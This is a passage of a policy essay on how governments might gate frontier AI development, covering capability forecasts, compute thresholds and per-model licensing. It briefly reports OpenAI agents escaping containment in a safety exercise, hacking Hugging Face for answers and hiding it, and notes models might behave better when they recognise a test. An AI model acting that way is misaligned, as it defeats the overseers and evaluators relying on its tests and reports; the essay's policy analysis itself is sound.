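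The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. A real company with alert security staff would be a harder target. But turning the safeguards off is the right way to measure capability, since an attacker might bypass them or steal the model.

A regulator who had to decide in advance whether OpenAI could build Sol's successor, using only the number of successful break-ins, would have seen only zeros and no trend to extend. Ten failures in ten attempts would be weak evidence that a model can't break in, because a model with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 6 per cent of the time. An attacker may need only one success in 20 attempts, which would cost less than $3,400 at $168 a run.

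An earlier warning came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. A cautious forecaster could have concluded that models would eventually beat harder networks, but would have struggled to predict that they would go so soon from no successes on the hardest one to success in every completed run.

### How far below the line to stop

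Broad measures of capability are steadier. One is the time horizon, used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimates that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks.

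A regulator could use such a trend to set a safety margin. Suppose it wants no model with a time horizon above 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, and must decide on each model six months before the model is ready. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about 3.2 times in six months, so the regulator would have to start refusing new models when the best existing one reached about 50 hours. Public models would go from 27 hours to that level in a little over three months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months. At that rate, the regulator could have waited until the best model reached about 88 hours.

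These figures assume that the next model stays on the trend. A regulator worried about an unusually large jump would want a wider margin, but that would also rule out more models that would have turned out to be safe. The time horizon is also a rough guide to danger. A regulator could forecast that models will soon handle week-long software tasks and still not know which one will first be able to break into a hardened network.

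Testing during training can reduce the guesswork. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, called checkpoints, and evaluators could test each one and stop the run if the model came close to the line. The approval would cover the run only up to the next test. The tests would have to be frequent enough to catch a sudden improvement, and evaluators would need to give each checkpoint some of the extra training and tools that the finished model would have, or they would underestimate what the model could do. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher biological threshold, but doubts that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance.

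Tests can also be dangerous. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. An evaluator testing whether a checkpoint can break out of its test environment has to be confident that the environment will hold even if the checkpoint has that ability.

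Forecasts, margins and checkpoint tests work best together. A government can use forecasts from smaller runs to reject proposals that are plainly too dangerous, add a margin to allow for forecast errors, and use checkpoint tests to stop a run that improves faster than expected. These methods would not have made the Astra results easy to predict, so a government that considered a single crossing catastrophic would need a very wide margin.

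### Whether the Act covers models already in use

The Act's list of precursor traits works as a safety margin of this kind. A system that automates AI research may be far from superintelligence, but the sponsors would ban it because it could lead to it. Reason's main objection is that AI already in use has these traits, so the Act would outlaw it.

The definition of superintelligence itself probably doesn't cover released models, at least as Stan reports it. Axios notes that OpenAI released Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Roll Call describes AGI as AI that could equal human reasoning. If Brockman is right, Astra would come close to the summary's "match or exceed", but under the later wording it would still have to beat human performance in most domains. METR finds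 that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but those tasks are a small part of what people do.

A court would also have to decide which humans to compare a model with. Today's best models would probably beat the average adult on written questions in most academic subjects. They would do much worse against a leading specialist in each field, especially on work that takes months. The definition's other part, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is far beyond any ability in the AI Security Institute's results.

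Reason's case is much stronger on the precursor traits. It points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The institute's results support the first claim. Reason also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its research and development. It accepts that people could dispute whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Anthropic's biological threshold is further evidence, since a model that can help make known types of weapon seems to fit the trait on weapons design.

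If even one trait is enough for a ban, the leading released models are probably inside the banned class. Casar's description of the bill supports this reading, since Roll Call reports that he highlighted its ban on systems that display precursor characteristics. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A developer who went ahead after a forecast showed a serious chance of a listed trait might therefore be committing a crime, even if they hoped to avoid the trait.

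Resistbot's public petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, responds to the complaint about vague definitions. It accepts that the meaning of superintelligence is contested, but cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries require expert interpretation, and that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent. This is a good argument for a safety margin, but it doesn't address the objection that the margin already covers models in everyday use.

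Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. Both sponsors also describe the bill's target more narrowly than the bill does. Sanders describes superintelligence as an artificial mind that is smarter than any human and able to operate beyond our control. In remarks excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar describes it as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. Ordinary use of today's released models doesn't fit either description.

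The sponsors could also defend the wider ban openly. Casar says that some models are already too powerful to control properly, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists the supervised removal of dangerous capabilities among the new agency's jobs. If developers could remove a prohibited ability without damaging the rest of the model, people could keep using a safer version. This would be more moderate than destroying the model, but the removal would have to be thorough and hard to reverse. Otherwise, the result would still be a model that someone could easily modify.

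Casar later suggested a narrower bill in an interview released on 11 November. He said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Banning one ability would leave fewer definitions to argue over, but the drafters would still have to decide how much AI research to let AI do, because developers already use it for a growing share of that work.

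## Deciding by how much computing power is used

Lawmakers can avoid most of these arguments over definitions by setting a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, such as 10^25 FLOP. One decision would then cover every model on the same side of the threshold, and courts would not have to interpret words like "greatly".

### Why regulators like to count compute

A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts and measure it as the run goes on. An outsider can check the figure without seeing the model. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments use compute as a stand-in for capability because capability tests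 often come too late.

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about twice that, or another 4.

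Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) FLOP, or about 3.6 × 10^25. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 used in American rules. A company planning such a model knows the parameter and token counts well in advance because it has to reserve the chips.

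The firm that rents out the chips can work out much the same figure from how many chips its customer used and for how long. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 FLOP a second, so 16,000 of them running at 40 per cent of top speed need just over two months for this run. The firm can therefore tell a regulator roughly how big the run was without knowing what the model is for.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's line. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the line.

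Compute is also hard to cut without weakening the model if the training methods stay the same. Training costs rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, so a threshold in this range does not affect most universities and small start-ups.

### A closer look or a refusal

Governments can use a computing-power threshold as a filter, to choose which models to examine more closely, or as a cap, to forbid every training run above it. Mistakes do much more harm with a cap. A cap would block a harmless model entirely, while a filter would only put its developer through some unnecessary testing and paperwork. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, other rules may still catch it under a filter, but a government that relies on a cap has in effect approved it.

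Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an "initial filter". They argue that compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its capabilities, and capabilities predict its risk, but each prediction is imprecise. A regulator should therefore use compute to decide whom to question, and use the answers to decide what safeguards to require. Regulators in other fields also use such filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, without assuming that every one is harmful.

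The EU AI Act is a filter of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm). The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission but may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact (Article 51, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

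American rules have used a higher threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, describe their security and share their safety test results. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses 10^26. Developers above that threshold can train models without the state's permission, but they must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents, and the larger companies among them must also publish a safety framework.

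Two proposals from 2025 would use the amount of training compute to decide whether a model may be built. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Models that existed before the treaty could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training, because many are already public and nobody could recall them.

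To enforce this, the coalition would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to do 10^22 FLOP, so they would need about two years for a secret training run near the banned level. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they treat compute as an available substitute. They cite as a precedent the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

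The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would set a much higher cap. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) proposes hard limits on both training and running AI. Its appendixes set these limits at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP a second for running a system, and would have American companies register every run above 10^25 FLOP.

Whether the planned run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP could go ahead would vary greatly between these rules. The table includes the temporary pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, under which the amount of compute would also settle whether a model may be built.

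| Rule or proposal | Main line for training | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developer notifies, tests and secures the model |
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10^26 | No report needed |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | No duties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as reported | 10^25 | Paused until a new department is ready |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Forbidden |
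| Aguirre | 10^27 | Allowed after registration |

Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than Scher and colleagues'. Scher and colleagues set theirs below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025, while Aguirre's left room for growth, though perhaps not for long. According to Belfield, the largest training runs in 2024 used 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 FLOP in less than a year and a half.

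### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute by improving algorithms and choosing, cleaning and writing better training data.

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train takes a ninth as much two years later, or about 1.1 × 10^25. The later model may be just as dangerous, but a 10^26 threshold no longer covers it, and the EU's 10^25 threshold only just does. Training also takes fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 but would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. An inspector looking for that run in 2024 would have to watch many more buildings.

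The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study, and most newer estimates of training efficiency are higher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools four estimates and gets a lower rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. However, one of the four concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than train one, and he gives it the most attention because he is interested in AI doing research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

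Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability and estimated how much compute each step up the scale requires. Their central estimate is a sixfold improvement a year. But they had to infer the value of extra compute from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the estimate depends heavily on which family is used. It is fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. The full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

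An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of about tenfold algorithmic progress a year when all kinds of training are counted, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author says the guess could easily change. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the top end of the estimates. It looks at how quickly later models reach the level of an earlier one.

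| Yearly improvement | Compute needed two years later for what took 10^26 FLOP | Time until it takes less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold (the 2024 study) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60-fold (MIRI Technical Governance Team) | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

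A legislature could more or less keep up with the slowest of these rates by revising its threshold every couple of years, but it could not keep up with a sixtyfold rate. The evidence is too poor to rule out either rate, though three- to tenfold seems the safest planning assumption. A regulator mainly worried that a small company will reproduce last year's most dangerous model should lean towards the higher figures, because copying a known result is easier than being first.

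A compute cap might slow this drift, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles the value of compute at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most measured progress to a few such methods, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An earlier study estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold over ten years, but the gain may have been only twentyfold for small runs of around 10^16 FLOP. If so, developers gained much of their efficiency by using older methods in larger runs, which a cap would prevent.

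Counting on this would be unwise. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the larger figures are extrapolations over five orders of magnitude. As the Epoch AI essay points out, models also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better data. A compute cap wouldn't stop developers from improving their data.

### What the count can miss

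The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Each token of an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and another 6 to learn from. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them, this adds 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 5.2 × 10^25.

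Heim and Koessler would not count this later training. In 2024 it usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and they thought it impractical to measure compute again every time someone fine-tuned a model. Yet they report that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, could then perform like one trained with up to 1.8 × 10^26. The 1 per cent figure also predates reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning. The EU's recitals, SB 53 and the MIRI draft all count later training, which seems right.

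A finished model can also do better by spending more compute on each answer, either reasoning at length or trying many times and keeping the best attempt. The 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token it produces. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning about a problem instead of 1,000, it uses a hundred times as much compute on that problem, but its training compute stays the same. This is also becoming more affordable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering has been falling five- to tenfold a year.

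Aguirre's second limit, 10^20 FLOP a second, is meant to deal with this. That is about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed, enough for the 400-billion-parameter model to produce 125 million tokens a second. The limit would stop a single AI system from using all of the largest known data centre, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, but it would hardly affect how long a model could work on one problem. It would therefore restrict a system's size, such as the number of copies working together, more than its cleverness.

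Distillation causes a different problem, since the smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute. If a developer achieved the same ratio with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, the smaller model would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would fall below the EU's threshold. That ratio comes from a small, old model and may not hold at the frontier. Aguirre proposes adding the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total, which works only if the regulator knows which larger model was used.

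These problems weaken a cap much more than a filter. Avoiding a filter saves a developer some paperwork, which is seldom worth redesigning a model for. A cap gives every company that wants a better model a strong reason to look for whatever the regulator fails to count.

### Which way the line should move

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved, and the Commission can do so without a new law. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision along with a mechanism for developers to rebut the presumption. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported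 in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

The US federal government dropped its threshold. California kept the same number in SB 53, but the law requires a state agency to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state to make sure it could replace both the number and the measure itself if necessary.

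France and Germany want to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Either change can make sense, depending on the threshold's purpose. A government that wants to watch only the few largest developers has to raise its threshold as their spending grows, and Belfield describes the 10^26 threshold as one that should rise for this reason. A government that wants to catch every model with a certain level of ability has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, if the largest runs grew fivefold a year, the first threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the second would fall to 1.1 × 10^25, leaving the two more than 200-fold apart.

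Heim and Koessler accept that it isn't obvious which way the threshold should move. A regulator might raise it after learning that models just above it are fairly harmless, or because so many small companies have crossed it that oversight has become too expensive. This uncertainty is manageable when the threshold is used as a filter. Setting it somewhat too low wastes effort, but the regulator can limit the waste by excusing harmless models quickly.

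### Falling caps and extra tests

A cap can be lowered as methods improve, and both proposals provide for this. Aguirre would have an international agency adjust the limit in either direction. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to be halved about every seven and a half months to keep permitted capabilities at the same level. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would have to be halved about every three and a half months. Two rival governments would find such frequent cuts hard to sustain.

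A cap set far below the computing power needed for a dangerous model can keep working for some years as training methods improve. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a catastrophic model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow only a thousandth of that. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the cap would prevent such a model for a little over six years. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would do so for three. Nobody knows the real figure, which is why Scher and colleagues set their cap so low. A cap that low would also forbid many harmless models.

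They don't expect a falling cap to be enough on its own. If it had to keep falling, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone may have cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to two years' progress at the usual rate. They would therefore ban research that advances frontier AI and allow monitored runs to use only methods from an approved list.

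This reply follows from their premises, but it means that the treaty would have to govern what researchers work on as well as training runs. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could manage this through interviews and whistleblowers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That argument is harder to make now than it was in 2025, because AI companies report that their own models speed up their research, as Tadepalli notes, and inspectors can't interview a model's copies the way they interview staff.

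The other reply is to add criteria. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones. *Keep the Future Human* sets out tiers based on whether a system is highly autonomous, general and intelligent. A developer planning a system with all three properties would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training, even if the run was far below the cap of 10^27 FLOP. The cap would then be a backstop for systems the tiers had missed. For Aguirre's purposes, it must not let too many dangerous systems through, but he concedes that some powerful and dangerous ones might still fit under it, and claims only that it could probably prevent runaway superintelligence.

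Extra criteria help a filter more than a cap. Models caught by a filter are then tested, and harmless ones can be cleared, but a model forbidden by a cap is never built, so nobody can find out whether forbidding it was a mistake. The MIRI draft reduces this problem by letting its technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, but somebody would have to judge each proposal on its merits.

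The draft already requires such judgements below its cap. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, data and an estimate of the compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing and could demand changes first. The technical body could pause the run if the unfinished model showed worrying abilities. Belfield thinks ordinary notification rules could develop the same way, with regulators first asking for a risk assessment before each frontier run and eventually deciding whether it may go ahead.

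## Deciding on each model or training run

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would examine one training run at a time, but only runs below the cap. Other proposals base the main decision on that kind of examination. A regulator studies one model and makes a decision that applies only to that model.

### Evidence about one model

In 1937 the American drug company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug doctors already used widely against strep infections. The company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts the disaster because it led Congress to require evidence that each new drug was safe before a company could sell it. Anyone asked whether to approve sulfanilamide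 in general would reasonably have said yes, because the danger was only in Massengill's liquid version.

Frontier models can differ as much as the tablets and the liquid did. Two companies might each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one on data with detailed virology removed and the other on everything it can find. Both models would fall on the same side of any compute threshold, and only testing them would show which one could help someone grow a virus. Models from the same company can also differ sharply, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on the AI Security Institute's hardest network.

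A decision on one model also gives the regulator specific terms to enforce. The approval can list the safeguards the model must have and the uses the company may sell it for. If the company later drops a safeguard, it has broken the terms of that model's licence, and the regulator can suspend that model and leave the rest in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspended a single aircraft model in 2024, when it grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX until inspectors had checked the aircraft, while other airliners kept flying.

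Salvador adds that companies know far more about their models than officials do and seldom volunteer that information. A company that can't sell a model without approval has to hand over its evidence or wait.

Deciding on a new model would take longer than a radiologist's decision about one patient, because the regulator has to find out what the model does before judging whether it is worth the risk.

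### One scheme, from first idea to daily use

Salvador's plan has never been law. It borrows from the FAA's type certification, the agency's process for approving new aircraft designs. Salvador chose it largely for its safety record, citing a count of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people in an aircraft type the FAA had certified.

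The plan has five phases. A developer needs the approval of a hypothetical Federal AI Administration to move from one to the next.

During ideation, the company's engineers collect ideas for a new model and talk informally with the regulator about which features they could show to be safe. The company then reports how much compute it plans to use, and the project enters the full process if the figure is above 10^26 FLOP. Most smaller projects leave the process, although the regulator may keep one with an unusual design. At this point the regulator has approved only the project's classification.

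Before training, a board of officials and independent experts examines an application in five parts:

- the model's design, training data and intended use
- a timetable, with the compute for each stage of training
- forecasts of how well the unfinished model will do on tests at various checkpoints, with a margin of error
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast
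- security at every data centre and office that will hold the model

If the board can verify all this, it issues a Training Authorization, which permits building one model at named data centres with a stated amount of compute.

The company's forecasts determine how much protection it must pay for. It will buy security it doesn't need if they are too high, and the regulator may interrupt the run if they are too low. Suppose the company forecast a score of 55 to 65 at the halfway checkpoint and the model scores 72. The company has to revise its later forecasts, and if these now predict a much more capable model, it must also tighten security. The board can also pause the run if it would probably not have authorised training based on the new forecasts.

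While the model trains, the regulator and the company also agree on the requirements it must meet and how to test them. The regulator leads on the list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the company leads on the testing plan. The FAA's equivalent requirements are very precise. For example, emergency lights must provide the required illumination for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. A design with unusual features gets extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Salvador's example for AI is a model that turns out to be able to browse the internet by itself. The regulator might then require it to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should not access. The training phase ends when the regulator has checked both documents and received the final model.

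The company then runs the agreed tests and the regulator verifies the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator permits its release by issuing a deployment card, which states where and how the company may use the model. After deployment, the company has to maintain its safety and security measures. Salvador also wants the regulator to be able to order a recall, because a model can show new behaviour once many more people use it.

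Salvador proposes that the regulator and the company write the requirements during training, to save time. Training a frontier model takes months, while drug trials take years, so a separate planning phase would lengthen the AI process by a larger proportion. But a company can then be halfway through a training run before it knows what it must prove about the finished model, and the regulator will be negotiating the safety standard with a company that has already spent a great deal.

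The timetable is also out of date. In 2024, Salvador assumed that each developer would release a new generation every one or two years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December. If a regulator had taken six to ten months to review GPT-6 Astra, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with a new drug, it would still have been reviewing that model when GPT-6.2 Astra was ready. How much this matters would depend largely on whether the regulator treated GPT-6.2 Astra as a new model.

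### What American bills would approve

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed duties on developers for individual models, starting before training. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before starting a run, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It would also have had to assess the finished model, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have made these judgements without needing official approval to train or release the model, and been held accountable for them later. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were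 used in high-risk settings.

The federal bills of 2026 mostly concern release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, having already praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, he promises oversight of the most advanced "AI development". But according to Hashim and colleagues, a company would need a licence to release an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. The company would not need this licence to start a training run.

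Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as a disclosure bill. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the July version, which she introduced with Rep. Jay Obernolte, covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A summary of that version from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says the developer would have to publish a report on the capabilities, intended uses and risks of each new or substantially modified model, before or when it deployed the model. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The heavier duties depended on company size, which Rep. Obernolte's office tied to research spending.

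The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. But the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Harm that builds up gradually across many models and users would not count, however large the total.

Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined, would let the government block dangerous models but has no binding federal safety standards. Officials would therefore have to decide for each model what makes it too dangerous. They could judge each model on its own evidence, but developers would have little idea what they must do to avoid being blocked.

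Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make blocking a model much harder, because the government would have to show a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, so each case would have to be argued largely from scratch.

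One reason to involve a judge is that officials can use a power over individual models to punish a company they dislike, which is harder to do with a rule that covers a whole class. Hashim, who is very critical of Anthropic's draft, thinks the company wrote it to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. But a company can get that protection without making the government sue first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the government block an unsafe model's release and let the company then challenge the decision in federal court.

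| Proposal | What the government decides | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Salvador's plan | Whether a company may train a model above 10^26 FLOP, and later whether it may release it | No training and no release |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Nothing in advance | Training and release go ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Whether a company may release an advanced model | No release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Whether to block a dangerous model | Release goes ahead |
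| Senate negotiators' draft | Whether to block the release of an unsafe model | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | Whether to ask a court to block a model | Release goes ahead |

The last column matters most when evidence arrives slowly. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and officials need three months to understand it. Under a licence, the model stays off the market until June. If officials only have the power to block, it goes on sale in March unless they act on partial results. Under Anthropic's draft, they would also have to convince a judge. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, a block in June achieves very little because people will already have copied them.

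Only Salvador's plan would require permission to train. The SAFE AI Act could limit training indirectly through its bounds on growth, but it too would test individual models only after they are built. All the other proposals in the table would let a company build a model that it may never be allowed to sell.

### Reviews under an unpublished framework

The federal government already reviews models before release. In June 2026, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not released the framework behind it, so the public could not tell which models it covered, who had access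 to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

A voluntary review can work like a licence if companies expect trouble for skipping it, and they have some reason to. In July, Rep. Lieu's office said the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

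The secrecy removes much of the benefit of deciding on each model separately. Outsiders can't hold a company to conditions they have never read, and other developers can't learn from one approval what the next will require, the way aircraft makers do from the FAA's published standards.

### Whether tests can support the decision

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell compare frontier AI with drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system that requires certain experiments and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. They find that this system suits frontier AI poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define, and several organisations may share the work of building and deploying it. Harm can spread to people who never used the model. Some possible harms are too uncertain for anyone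 to give them a sensible probability.

Rare failures are a problem even when everyone knows what to look for. If a model fails dangerously in a fraction p of its tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

(1 − p)^n

A model that fails a fraction p of its tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3/p tests without a failure. So if a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in a thousand tasks. A model that does ten million tasks a day could still fail almost 10,000 times a day. This estimate also holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave better when it recognises a test.

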